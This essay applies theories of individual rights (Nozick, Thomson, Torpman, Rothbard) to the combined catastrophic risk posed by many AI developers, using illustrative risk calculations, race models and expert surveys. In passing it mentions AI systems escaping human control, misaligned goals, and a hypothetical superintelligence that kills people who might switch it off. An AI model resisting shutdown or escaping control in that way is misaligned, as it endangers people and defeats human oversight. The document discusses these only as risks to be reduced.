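# Small Risks from Many AI Developers and the Theory of Individual Rights

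## What do theories of individual rights say about imposing risk?

A theory of individual rights holds that each person has certain claims that everyone else must respect, even when ignoring them would do more good overall. The best-known modern version comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he defended a "minimal state", limited to protecting people against force, theft and fraud and enforcing their contracts. He argued that a state that did more would violate the rights of the people it coerced. He started from the work of the seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke, who thought that people hold such rights even in a "state of nature", where no government exists.

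Anyone who applies a theory like this looks at one act and one possible victim at a time, and asks whether the act needed permission and whether the person who did it had permission. That works well for theft and assault, but much less well for danger that builds up from many sources. Suppose twenty companies develop powerful AI systems, and each adds a small chance of a catastrophe that would kill a great many people. The combined chance may be intolerable, even though each company can correctly say that its own share is slight. Nozick described the general form of this problem in 1974, using mines and trains as examples. He did not write about AI, so any verdict on AI developers extends his argument.

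### Boundaries, consent and constraints

Many libertarians begin with *self-ownership*, the idea that a person has the same sort of authority over her own body that she has over her possessions. According to *Libertarianism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this authority includes control over the use of one's body, the power to transfer that control, a claim to compensation from anyone who uses one's body without consent, and a right to restrain people who are about to do so. For example, a woman may shave her head or sell her hair to a wigmaker, but nobody may cut it off without her consent, even if others would benefit. Nozick mentions self-ownership only once. He relies more on the idea that people lead separate lives, so one person's gain does not make up for another's loss.

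Nozick pictures a person's rights as a line drawn around her in "moral space". A *boundary crossing* is an effect of one agent's act on another's body or property that only the owner may permit. Parking in a neighbour's driveway crosses a boundary, but painting one's own house a hideous colour does not, even if the neighbour minds the paint more than the car. Many other unwelcome effects also cross no boundary. Nozick's remarks on pollution cover soot that lands on houses, clothing and lungs, and he admits that nothing in them rules out a factory turning the sky a murky grey-green high above everyone's property.

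*Consent* makes it permissible to cross the boundary set by a person's rights. A dentist may drill a patient's tooth because the patient has agreed to what would otherwise be an assault.

A *side constraint* is a limit on what an agent may do, rather than a goal the agent tries to achieve. Someone whose goal is to minimize thefts would steal one bicycle if that prevented the theft of two others, but someone who accepts a side constraint against theft would not. In Nozick's example, a mob is burning and killing its way through a town, and punishing a man known to be innocent would calm it. Punishing him would reduce the number of people whose rights are violated, but Nozick holds that it is forbidden because it uses the man for other people's benefit.

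These constraints apply as strictly to people who want to prevent harm as to people who cause it. A government that shuts down a company uses force against its owners, so on this view it must explain to them what they did, or threatened to do, to somebody else. The case of the twenty AI developers therefore creates a difficulty for believers in rights that someone who simply adds up expected deaths doesn't face.

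The last pair of terms, *infringing* and *violating* a right, comes from *Some Ruminations on Rights*, a 1977 article on Nozick's book by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. Someone infringes a person's right by bringing about something that person had a right not to have happen, and violates it if doing so is also wrong. In Thomson's example, a child will die without a certain drug, and the only supply is in a locked box on the back porch of someone who is out of town. Breaking open the box infringes the owner's property rights but does not violate them. Thomson takes the fact that the rescuers owe the owner something afterwards for the box and the drug as evidence that he still had those rights. Someone who breaks a neighbour's window out of spite violates the neighbour's right, since nothing justifies the damage.

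Not everyone accepts the distinction. Spafford (2025), in *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism*, describes the rival "specificationist" reading of a similar case, in which a hiker breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard. On that reading, the cabin's owner never had a right against people who would otherwise die, so the hiker infringes nothing. Spafford also argues that an infringement does not always create a debt, because a person can infringe a right blamelessly by acting on good but misleading evidence. If he is right, Thomson can't use the debt as a general test of whether someone had a right. That objection does not refute the distinction, which is useful for risk because it allows an act to infringe a right and still be permissible.

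Nozick distinguishes these ideas less carefully than Thomson does. He uses "violate" for both, and Thomson complains that he is inconsistent about how much it would take to justify an infringement. In a footnote, Nozick asks whether side constraints give way when the alternative is "catastrophic moral horror", and says he hopes largely to avoid the question. The question is harder to avoid for someone worried about AI. But a person who restrains developers to prevent such a horror is invoking an exception to rights, and has not shown that rights themselves support the restraint.

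### Why risk is awkward

An act crosses a boundary only if it actually reaches another person, and a risky act may reach nobody. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, describes a man who puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping stranger's head and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and the stranger feels no pain or fear. Still, as Smith points out, a bystander could have used force to stop the man, and a court could properly punish him, which is how people normally treat someone who infringes a right.

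The obvious repair is to add a right against exposure to risk to the right against harm. Smith's next example is a man making toast. There is some chance, perhaps one in billions, that the toaster starts a fire that kills his neighbour, yet nobody thinks the neighbour has a right that the man not make toast. Nobody is harmed when the toaster works normally or when the gun's chamber is empty, so the bare idea of a boundary crossing cannot explain why only the act with the gun is an outrage. If one extends the argument to an AI company that trains a system on its own computers, the company has also touched no one so far, but that alone does not determine whether the training is permissible.

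Waiting until someone's rights are actually violated is not much of an answer either. Nozick considers people he calls independents, who live among the clients of a private protection agency but insist on judging and punishing wrongdoers themselves. The agency could let an independent go ahead and penalise him afterwards if he punished the wrong man, but by then that man may be dead. Nozick asks, "Must one wait to act until afterwards?" and answers that the agency may step in at some probability short of certainty. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick*, he argues that the riskiness of the independent's procedure is enough to justify intervening.

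But Nozick also saw reasons against banning risky acts. An epileptic might drive all his life without hurting anyone. Banning him from driving may therefore prevent no harm, but nobody can tell in advance. Nozick asks why the epileptic should bear the whole burden of other people's ignorance. He thought a society would be a poor example of a free one if it banned every risky act by people who couldn't compensate for the possible damage.

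### Nozick's three options

For any act that risks a boundary crossing, Nozick lists three possibilities:

1. Prohibit the act and punish whoever does it, even if he pays for any damage or turns out to have crossed no boundary.
2. Permit the act, provided the agent compensates the people whose boundaries he actually crosses.
3. Permit the act, provided the agent compensates everyone he exposes to the risk, whether or not he ends up crossing their boundaries.

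Compensation is "full" when it leaves the victim no worse off than she would have been without the act.

It is slightly surprising that Nozick, a defender of inviolable rights, would let people cross those rights if they pay compensation. Sobel (2012), in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, calls this policy "cross and compensate" and stresses that it lets a person plan a crossing in advance, so long as he pays adequately. In law, a *property rule* protects a thing when nobody may take it without the owner's agreement, and a *liability rule* protects it when others may take it and pay. According to *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nozick's chapter on risk treats rights as claims under a liability rule, which fits poorly with the rest of his book. Nozick partly concedes this, remarking that a system of permitted and paid-for crossings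 uses people as means.

He therefore needs reasons for prohibiting some acts outright. He argues from fear that people may prohibit an act they would dread even if they knew they would be fully compensated, because allowing such acts would frighten many people who never become victims and receive no compensation. A man who hears that a neighbour received $2,000 for a broken arm may think the neighbour lucky, but if he is told that someone may break his own arm next month and pay him the same amount, he will spend the month afraid.

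Under Nozick's principle of compensation, people who make themselves safer by forbidding an act that only might do harm must compensate those they stop for the resulting disadvantage. For example, if other road users forbid a person with epilepsy to drive, they must help pay for that person's taxis.

Nozick noticed that the fear argument rests on the effects of *allowing* a kind of act, rather than on what the particular attacker did. The attacker didn't cause the general anxiety and could not have removed it by staying at home. Nozick wondered whether this made the argument too utilitarian, but he let it stand, which is a considerable concession for a theory that judges acts one at a time. The argument is also somewhat fragile. If people who grew up among random assaults came to tolerate them, Nozick says, fear would not be a very deep explanation of why assault is prohibited. He asks in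 a footnote whether a person who imposes a risk might hand out tranquillisers instead of compensation.

Of the two options that permit the act, paying only the people actually harmed costs much less to run, but it fails when the harm is death, because the dead cannot collect. Nozick suggests that a person could sell the right to any payment due on her death and enjoy the money while alive. That might work for railway accidents, but it would not work for a catastrophe large enough to destroy the company that owes the payment, the firm that bought the right to it, and the courts. This last point extends Nozick's argument, which he made with ordinary accidents in mind, to the worst outcomes people fear from AI.

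Paying everyone exposed avoids that difficulty and seems fairer, but Nozick thought it would be enormously expensive to work out the exact risk each agent imposes on each person and then transfer the money. He also considered a proposal by Charles Fried, under which people agree to let one another impose "normal" risks of death, each accepting some danger in exchange for the freedom to create some. Nozick objected that children may die from other people's risks before they can impose any of their own. This objection is stronger when applied to AI, because a few companies would create the risk and nearly everyone else would only bear it.

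### Many small risks at once

The discussion so far has covered one agent performing one act. Nozick briefly considers the case in which many people each do something slightly risky.

Each act, he supposes, is too unlikely to harm any given person for that person to worry about it. The same person might well fear a large number of such acts, because together they present a significant chance of harm. One act alone would cause no fear, since its risk falls below the level at which people become apprehensive, and one act fewer would probably leave the fear unchanged. So if different people do the acts, none of them is responsible for the fear, and it is hard to say that any of them caused a distinguishable part of it.

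The appeal to fear therefore supports prohibiting the acts taken together, but it does not clearly support prohibiting each one. Some of them could go ahead with no ill consequence if the others stopped, so Nozick says that banning every one would be unnecessarily stringent.

The thirteenth endnote to Nozick's fourth chapter shows how stringent a ban would be. To stop every such collection from forming, it would have to cover any act that risks a consequence people would fear if they expected it for certain, provided the act *could* belong to a collection of similar acts large enough to cause fear. Nozick remarks that this would cast a very wide net. It would catch the toaster, since people would fear a fatal fire that they knew was coming, and enough faulty toasters would alarm any street. The ban would apply even though the actual number of toasters alarms nobody, because it covers each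 act on account of a total that may never be reached.

If banning every risky act is too much and banning none leaves the danger in place, someone has to choose which acts may continue. This is the *selection problem*, and it is hard because the total risk must fall but no act is worse than the rest. Nozick mentions two ways of choosing. Society could tax each act, or it could decide which acts are valuable enough to keep. The second approach would allow mining and trains but forbid a compulsory game of Russian roulette, even if the gun had so many chambers that the game was no more dangerous to a passer-by than the trains. Either way, somebody needs the authority to set the tax or rank the activities, and in a state of nature nobody has it. Forming a government does not obviously supply that authority, because Nozick also claims that a group has no rights beyond those its members already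 hold. He hopes that some "invisible-hand" mechanism, in which people pursuing their own ends reduce the total risk without anyone directing them, might solve the problem instead, but he admits that no one has yet described it.

Nozick frames all this around fear, so his argument would give no protection to a public that felt no apprehension about AI because it did not understand the danger, however high the total risk. A very anxious public might fear even a single developer, whose act would then no longer be one of the below-threshold acts his puzzle is about. The more stable part of the passage is its structure, in which acts that each look innocent when judged alone add up to a total that someone would have good reason to stop.

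That structure raises two questions about AI developers. Does any single developer violate anyone's rights by adding a small chance of catastrophe to an intolerable total? If none does, may anyone limit the total risk?

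## How do small contributions from many developers add up?

The danger one developer adds depends on how the catastrophe would come about. Suppose that twenty developers each release one powerful AI system, and that each system would have a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it were the only one in the world. This figure is invented. Nobody has measured the chance for a real company, and it could be far higher or lower.

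A developer's *stand-alone risk* is the chance of catastrophe it would create if no other developer existed, here usually 0.5%. The *total risk* is the chance of catastrophe from all the developers together. A developer's *marginal risk* is the difference it makes to the total, given what the others do. People often confuse these three risks, and the table shows how much they can differ.

| How the catastrophe comes about | Stand-alone risk | Marginal risk | Total risk |
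|---|---|---|---|
| Each system may fail independently | 0.5% | 0.45 points | 9.5% |
| All the systems share one possible flaw | 0.5% | 0 | 0.5% |
| It takes at least fifteen releases | 0 | 0 | 9.5% (assumed) |
| Competition makes the others careless | 0.5% | 1.3 points | 10.4% |

### Independent risks

Each system has a 0.995 chance of causing no catastrophe. If the risks are independent, meaning that one system's failure makes no other failure more or less likely, the chance that all twenty cause none is 0.995^20, or about 0.905. The total risk is therefore about 9.5%. With nineteen developers it would be about 9.1%, so each developer's marginal risk is about 0.45 percentage points.

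Adding up the twenty risks gives 10%. The true total is a little lower because sometimes two systems would each have caused the catastrophe, and the second makes no difference. The blog post *marginal risk is bs* (2026) compares this to drawing two aces when one is enough to win.

The overlap hardly matters at 0.5%, but it dominates when the risks are large. A reader who commented on the post imagined three developers, each 80% likely to build an AI capable of killing everyone. The first to succeed decides the outcome, and there is only a 10% chance that it has made its system safe enough. The total risk is then 89.28%, compared with 86.4% for two developers. Each developer would pose a 72% risk on its own, but its marginal risk, the amount it adds to the risk from the other two, is only 2.88 percentage points. So a small marginal risk is no evidence that a project is safe, because the other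 projects may simply be very dangerous already.

Accidents with separate causes come closest to being independent. For example, one company's model might be stolen while another company misreads a safety test. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) reason roughly this way about AI systems escaping human control. If one risky model has a 1% chance of escaping, two such models could double the chance of an escape. They add that several escaped models might exchange code or amplify one another's harmful behaviour, which would raise the total risk above what independence implies.

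### A flaw that every system shares

Now suppose that all twenty developers train their systems in the same way, and that this method has a 0.5% chance of having a fatal flaw. Either every system has the flaw or none does, so the total risk is 0.5%, the same as for one developer alone. Each developer's marginal risk is zero. Even if nineteen of them stopped, the risk would still be 0.5%, because the last one would still be using the method.

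The real hazard that most resembles this is *misalignment* caused by techniques that the whole industry uses. A misaligned AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Some evidence suggests that different companies' systems tend to make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, models from three different companies, made on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. The errors of any two models had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Overlapping training data and similarities in architecture and training on human feedback may all contribute. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models make similar mistakes, and that larger and more accurate models do so more, which is especially worrying if the most capable models are also the most dangerous.

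These studies measured ordinary mistakes, though, and a shared tendency to misjudge an election is very different from a shared tendency to escape human control. The measurements also depend on researchers' choices. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that whether models seem to agree too much can change drastically with how researchers define independence and which models and questions they compare.

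The developers' risks probably fall somewhere between complete independence and a single shared flaw. If half of each developer's 0.5% came from a shared flaw and half from its own mistakes, the total would be about 5.1% and each marginal risk about 0.24 percentage points. Estimating the total by multiplying one company's risk by the number of companies therefore means assuming that little of the risk is shared.

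The marginal risk can also be close to zero in cases of deliberate misuse. A terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon may need only one sufficiently capable model, so once one is available, a second adds little risk. But Williams and colleagues point out that this holds only if the terrorist knows about the dangerous model, can easily switch to it and would gain nothing from using two models together. They doubt that all three conditions hold in practice. A terrorist might well use a famous model and never hear of the riskier one.

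### Harm that needs many contributions

In the cases so far, one system could cause the catastrophe. Suppose instead that society can absorb the strain of up to fourteen releases, but fifteen or more create a 9.5% chance of collapse. A developer who releases a system alone creates no risk of catastrophe. If all twenty release their systems, the risk would still be 9.5% if any one of them withdrew, so each developer's marginal risk is also zero.

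This is *overdetermination*, where the harm would still have occurred if any one contributor had held back. Williams and colleagues give the smaller example of a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Whether each contributor is responsible for such a harm is a separate question from how much difference each one makes.

The figure of zero also assumes that the developer knows what the others will do. If exactly fourteen others release their systems, the next release raises the risk from zero to 9.5%. If a developer thinks that each of its nineteen rivals has an independent 75% chance of releasing, it should put the chance that exactly fourteen do so at about 20%. By its own estimate, then, its release adds about 1.9 percentage points to the chance of collapse. That is several times the stand-alone risk in the independent case,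 even though this developer could do no catastrophic harm by itself.

If all twenty companies plan to release, six have to hold back to remove the danger. Any of the 38,760 possible groups of six would do. This is Nozick's selection problem in an especially pure form, since stopping any one company alone would not help.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a catastrophe of broadly this kind in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). The paper distinguishes two hypotheses about how AI might cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. On the *decisive* hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event. The standard example is a superintelligent system told to make paperclips, which seizes the world's resources and kills people who might switch it off. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event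 triggers a collapse from which it can't recover.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. By then, AI-generated falsehoods have made rational public debate nearly impossible, household devices are vulnerable to criminals, mass surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has destroyed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. A society without the earlier damage might have survived the attack, but in this one markets crash, riots spread, and governments that nobody trusts cannot coordinate a response, so regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

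The two pathways differ in where the harm starts, how it spreads and how fast it gets worse. In the decisive case, one superintelligence affects nearly every system that people depend on, and its growing power lets it gain more. In the accumulative case, many AI systems each damage part of society, and the damage interacts. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor.

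One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows that trouble can spread worldwide, but the world recovered from it, so the harder claim that a collapse could be permanent still rests mostly on the imagined scenario. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh accepts the complexity and calls for better monitoring and simulation.

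Her distinction only partly matches the difference between one developer and many. If twenty developers each risk a decisive catastrophe, the chances add up, but any catastrophe that occurs has a single culprit. In an accumulative catastrophe, the damage itself adds up, and there may be no culprit. Accumulative damage also has victims long before the collapse, such as people who suffer identity theft or unlawful surveillance. A theory of rights can explain in the usual way why each of these acts is wrong, but it will not easily account for their contribution to the collapse. Kasirzadeh does not discuss theories of rights, so this last point extends her argument.

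### Competition that makes others careless

A developer can also add to the danger by changing how its rivals behave. Suppose nineteen developers each carry a 0.5% risk, and a twentieth joins with the same risk. To keep up, each of the nineteen cuts some testing, and its risk rises to 0.55%. The total risk rises from 9.1% to 10.4%, so the newcomer's marginal risk is 1.3 percentage points, more than twice its stand-alone risk. Most of the increase comes from accidents that other companies would cause.

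Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, presents an economic model of this sort of pressure, in which three companies decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any company destroys what all three stand to gain, but a company that finishes earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize. Each company therefore takes account of only part of the danger it creates, and fears losing the prize if it slows down. When the companies race, going from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field takes 18 months in the model and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a shared rule on research spending, it takes 69 months and carries a 4.1% chance.

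Those figures are illustrations. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's worked example, and chose the strength of competition so that the companies would race at that speed. The more useful result is that when one company slows down to the common-rule pace, its rivals slow down part of the way too, so its restraint reduces the danger they pose as well as its own. But Gan warns that this depends on how the prize works, and that rivals need not respond this way.

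Adding competitors also has a more complicated effect than the invented example suggests. If the industry's total danger at a given level of research effort does not depend on the number of companies, each company races harder as more join. If every extra company brings a fixed danger, each may slow down in response, which would reduce the risk a newcomer adds. The total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

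There is a little evidence about how people behave in such a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised a player's chance of a setback on winning or tying the race, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that attitudes to risk would predict their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

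Players were more likely to make an unsafe choice if their opponent had made one in the previous round. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, although the statistical support for that was weaker. These findings were exploratory, made after the planned tests had failed, so they need to be replicated. In the game, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI company also risks other people's lives. We can't tell from the experiment whether that would make the company's managers more or less careful.

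### What experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent survey on both the size of AI risks and who should deal with them. It was a *Delphi study*, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025; 214 people completed all three. For 24 kinds of risk, experts in the relevant area divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

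The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as they were. The highest average estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, and the average for competition among developers or states was 16.6%. Assuming instead that organisations and governments made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the experts still put five above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

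Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability of these risks, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated. If 24 risks each had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 71% if the risks were independent, but could be as low as 5% if they all rose and fell together. The survey therefore doesn't show how the risks combine, which is what the twenty-developer example depends on.

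The individual estimates also call for some caution. The participants were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, so they may have been more worried than other experts. They had no proven record as forecasters. Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but for events much worse than a $100 billion loss, such as 800 million deaths. This difference in definitions may explain much of the gap.

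The experts rated those who create or control the risks as much more responsible for them than those who suffer from them. On a scale from 1 to 5, developers of general-purpose AI received median responsibility scores of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies scored 4 or 5 for most of them. Members of the public affected by AI mostly scored 2 or 3 for responsibility, but 4 or 5 for vulnerability. Saeri and colleagues warn of an "accountability sink", in which responsibility shared among many ends up belonging to nobody.

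The survey does not establish that any particular developer wrongs anyone. It defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, ability to help and causal influence, and asked about developers as a group. An expert could rate the group's responsibility 5 out of 5 and still believe that no single company's contribution violates a right.

### Why each step can look small

Companies usually decide about one release at a time, so they have to choose what to compare it with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper, describes two baselines. A *pre-AI baseline* is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A *post-AI baseline* includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper reports that companies are inconsistent about which they use. It also warns that under a post-AI baseline, each model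 may look only slightly riskier than the last while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

The twenty developers show how this happens. Suppose their risks are independent, they release their systems one after another, and a rule allows any release that adds no more than 0.5 percentage points to the risk already present:

- The first release adds 0.50 points, and the total is 0.5%.
- The fifth adds 0.49 points, and the total is 2.5%.
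- The tenth adds 0.48 points, and the total is 4.9%.
- The twentieth adds 0.45 points, and the total is 9.5%.

Every release passes, and later ones pass by a wider margin. If a company did exceed the limit, it could split its release into several smaller ones and reach the same result just as quickly. *marginal risk is bs* also describes this loophole.

A limit expressed as a percentage of the existing risk can be worse, because the increases compound. If each new model may be 10% more dangerous than the one before, a risk of 0.5% grows to about 3.4% after twenty steps. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could make risk grow exponentially. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise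 in deaths from shark attacks. Absolute limits would stop the compounding, but the list above already uses absolute terms and still reaches 9.5%.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, calls this problem "risk creep". But it also sees drawbacks in a fixed baseline, because threats change for reasons unrelated to AI and a company that holds to an old standard may fall behind less careful rivals. The concern about rivals is partly why some companies' safety policies take competitors' actions into account. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists shifting baselines as an unsolved problem, because the overall risk could rise without anyone detecting it.

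*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* recommends that companies state which baseline they use, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. A pre-AI baseline would at least show the combined risk growing, but it would not settle which developers must stop. If the total were limited to 5%, the first ten developers could go ahead, but the eleventh could not, because it would bring the total to 5.4%. The eleventh system is no more dangerous than the first, so its developer could fairly complain that it was stopped only because it came later.

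## Does even the smallest imposed risk violate a right?

On the strictest theory of rights, the eleventh developer has no special grievance, because the first ten had no right to go ahead either. The size of a boundary crossing does not matter on this theory. Sobel notes that Nozick described a natural-rights tradition in which stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights. If the same is true of risk, every developer that exposes people to even a small chance of catastrophe without their consent infringes their rights.

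If even the smallest imposed risk violated a right, twenty small risks would be impermissible together because each was already impermissible alone, unless something justified it. The selection problem would also disappear, since all twenty developers would have to stop until everyone they endanger had agreed. But this follows only if tiny effects on other people count as crossings, and if a mere chance of an effect counts even when the effect never comes.

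### Torpman's argument about emissions

Torpman (2016), in *Libertarianism and Climate Change*, gives a detailed defence of the first claim as it applies to greenhouse gases. Climate change results from the emissions of billions of people, but he concludes that one person's emissions can still violate someone's rights if she emits more than she needs to live on and does nothing to cancel out the excess.

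Torpman begins by separating rights from harm. A boxer who lands a punch harms his opponent but infringes no right, since the opponent agreed to fight. An intruder who enters a house and leaves no trace infringes the owner's rights without harming anyone. So he does not need to show that one person's emissions harm anyone, which would be difficult. The philosopher John Broome estimated that a year's emissions by one person in a rich country shorten other people's lives by a few days in total. Spread over billions of people, that is a tiny fraction of a second each, and a theory that treats people as separate cannot add these fractions into one larger loss, because no single person suffers it.

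Emissions, however, do cross boundaries on the strict view, which counts anything physical that an agent sends onto another's body or property, whether a fist, a bullet, a sound wave or a molecule. Volcanic ash does not count, because no agent sent it. Some of a car's exhaust spreads through the atmosphere to other people, so the driver crosses their boundaries.

Whether the driver also infringes their rights depends on consent. Torpman thinks that someone who freely and knowingly does a certain kind of thing implicitly permits others to do it too. Everybody breathes and eats, so everybody permits *subsistence emissions*, the emissions people need to make to live. A poor farmer who emits no more than that has not permitted anyone to fly to London for the weekend. Torpman counts only actual consent, so it doesn't matter whether the farmer would fly too if he could afford it. Emissions above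 the subsistence level therefore infringe the rights of people who emit less.

He finds no justification for these infringements, because people can avoid the extra emissions, do not produce them in self-defence or to prevent a catastrophe, and can now foresee their effects. He also rejects Nozick's suggestion that a person may cross a boundary and pay compensation afterwards, because he thinks compensation makes up for a wrong without making it permissible.

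He does offer one way out, *offsetting*, which means removing a tonne of greenhouse gas from the atmosphere, or preventing someone else from emitting it, for every tonne one emits. Offsetting cannot undo the crossing. The gas from a flight spreads quickly, while newly planted trees absorb it slowly, so the people who benefit from the trees may not be the people the gas reached. But if a traveller adds nothing to climate change in the end, other people lose their main reason for refusing consent.

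The argument has some odd results because consent depends on each person's own conduct. Someone who offsets all her emissions no longer consents to other people's, so anyone else who can offset must do so too. If everyone emitted more than they needed, everyone would have consented, and the argument would not show that anyone acted wrongly. Torpman accepts both results.

Torpman does not write about AI, but one can extend his argument to it. Twenty developers that all train powerful systems would have implicitly permitted the risks they create for one another, while nearly everyone else would have permitted nothing. People who use AI products are a harder case. Torpman suggests that those who chose to work in the first factories may have accepted the smoke, so perhaps users who know about the danger accept it too. People who never use AI could still object. Nozick would not have counted any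 of this as consent, since he thought tacit consent worthless.

A developer might also try to offset its risk by paying for safety work that makes other companies' systems less dangerous by the same amount. This would avoid one difficulty with planting trees to offset carbon emissions, because an AI catastrophe would threaten largely the same people whichever company caused it. But someone would first have to measure both the risk the developer adds and the risk the safety work removes.

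### Rothbard's retreat

The economist Murray Rothbard, a leading American libertarian, at first held a similarly strict view. In 1970 he wrote that the remedy for air pollution was to forbid anyone to put pollutants into the air, and added "Period." In *For a New Liberty* (1973), he called air pollution as much an act of aggression as arson. He compared economists who weighed its costs against its benefits to people who had defended slavery by arguing that abolition would raise the price of cotton. In *Libertarianism and Pollution*, the philosopher Matt Zwolinski admires Rothbard for taking the principle seriously but thinks he overlooked that it also forbids much else, such as lighting a fire in one's own yard.

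Rothbard (1982), in *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution*, gave up part of this position. Radio waves pass through everyone's house and body, and he did not want to ban radio, so he decided that a crossing counts as an invasion only if it interferes with the owner's use or enjoyment of the property. Smoke and bad smells qualify automatically. Radio waves, low-level radiation and gases that nobody can see or smell qualify only if the victim proves that they did harm. He also held that a factory that started polluting when the surrounding land was unused may go on polluting to the same degree, because its earlier use of the air gave it a right to do so.

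Torpman objects that a test based on what people can detect would permit someone to molest a person who is asleep. Rothbard can answer this because he treated contact by a solid object as an invasion whether or not it did damage. Zwolinski's objection is more serious. Rothbard believed that value is subjective, so if a homeowner says that radio waves spoil his enjoyment of his house, it is hard to see how Rothbard can tell him that they don't. A commentary from the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE) defends Rothbard by pointing out that he set out his principles of liability, causation and proof before he discussed radio waves. That describes the article fairly, but it doesn't resolve who decides what counts as interference.

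For AI developers, Rothbard's rules about risk and proof matter more than his exception for radio waves. He argued that nobody may use force against a person who has not begun an overt act of aggression, and that risk alone does not make an act aggression. He rejected building codes because they burden builders whose buildings have never collapsed. He would presumably have rejected a law requiring companies to test AI systems before releasing them for the same reason.

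If harm did follow, the victims would have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a particular company caused it. Where several companies pollute separately, Rothbard would make each pay only for its own share. The victims would have to prove those shares, and he admitted that they would generally "accomplish very little". He also approved when a court dismissed a suit on behalf of more than seven million residents of Los Angeles County against 293 companies. So although he had likened pollution to arson, his rules would leave many polluters with little to fear. Twenty AI developers would have even less to fear, at least until harm occurred.

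### When nothing has touched anyone

The second claim is harder to defend than the first. A molecule of exhaust physically lands on someone, but an AI system that might kill everyone, and never does, may not physically affect anyone. The philosopher Peter Railton uses the term *pure risk* for cases where an activity raises the chance that a person will suffer wrongful harm without physically changing her or her property. Torpman holds that on the traditional libertarian theory, an infringement counts as one however small it is, but a merely probable infringement does not.

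The economist David Friedman, himself a libertarian, doubts that libertarians can treat risk so differently. He takes a case much like Smith's, in which someone aims a revolver at another person's head, and asks what happens if the gun has a thousand chambers, or a million. He reasons that if shooting someone is coercion, so is an act with some probability of shooting someone, and that libertarians may then never do anything that might injure another person without that person's consent.

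Torpman replies that this does not follow, because a small chance of an effect, unlike a small effect, may have no effect at all. But his reply applies equally to Smith's act with the revolver, since the chamber was empty. If that act still wrongs the victim, the theory needs an addition to explain why.

The simplest option would be a new basic principle that forbids acts likely to violate someone's rights. Torpman sets it aside because it would replace the traditional theory, and anyone who adopts it also has to say how likely a violation must be for an act to be forbidden.

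He is more sympathetic to the idea that a risk can cross a boundary by restricting someone's freedom. If a neighbour releases poisonous gas just outside your window, you can no longer open it safely, even if you never try. But this covers only some risks. The Deepwater Horizon oil rig, which exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010 and killed eleven people, had not restricted anyone's freedom in this way before it exploded. An AI system running in a data centre is more like the rig, since it can put people at risk without limiting what they can safely do.

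Frightening someone might also count as crossing a boundary. Thomson argued that if people have rights against physical hurts, it is hard to see why they have none against mental ones, which may last longer. Torpman agrees that someone who frightens another person by endangering him can cross a boundary. But this view, like Nozick's argument from fear, would not cover a risk that nobody has noticed. Sobel thinks libertarians can't accept even this limited view, because people may rationally fear falling down a well and finding that nobody has to help them, and libertarians deny that this fear gives them a right to be rescued.

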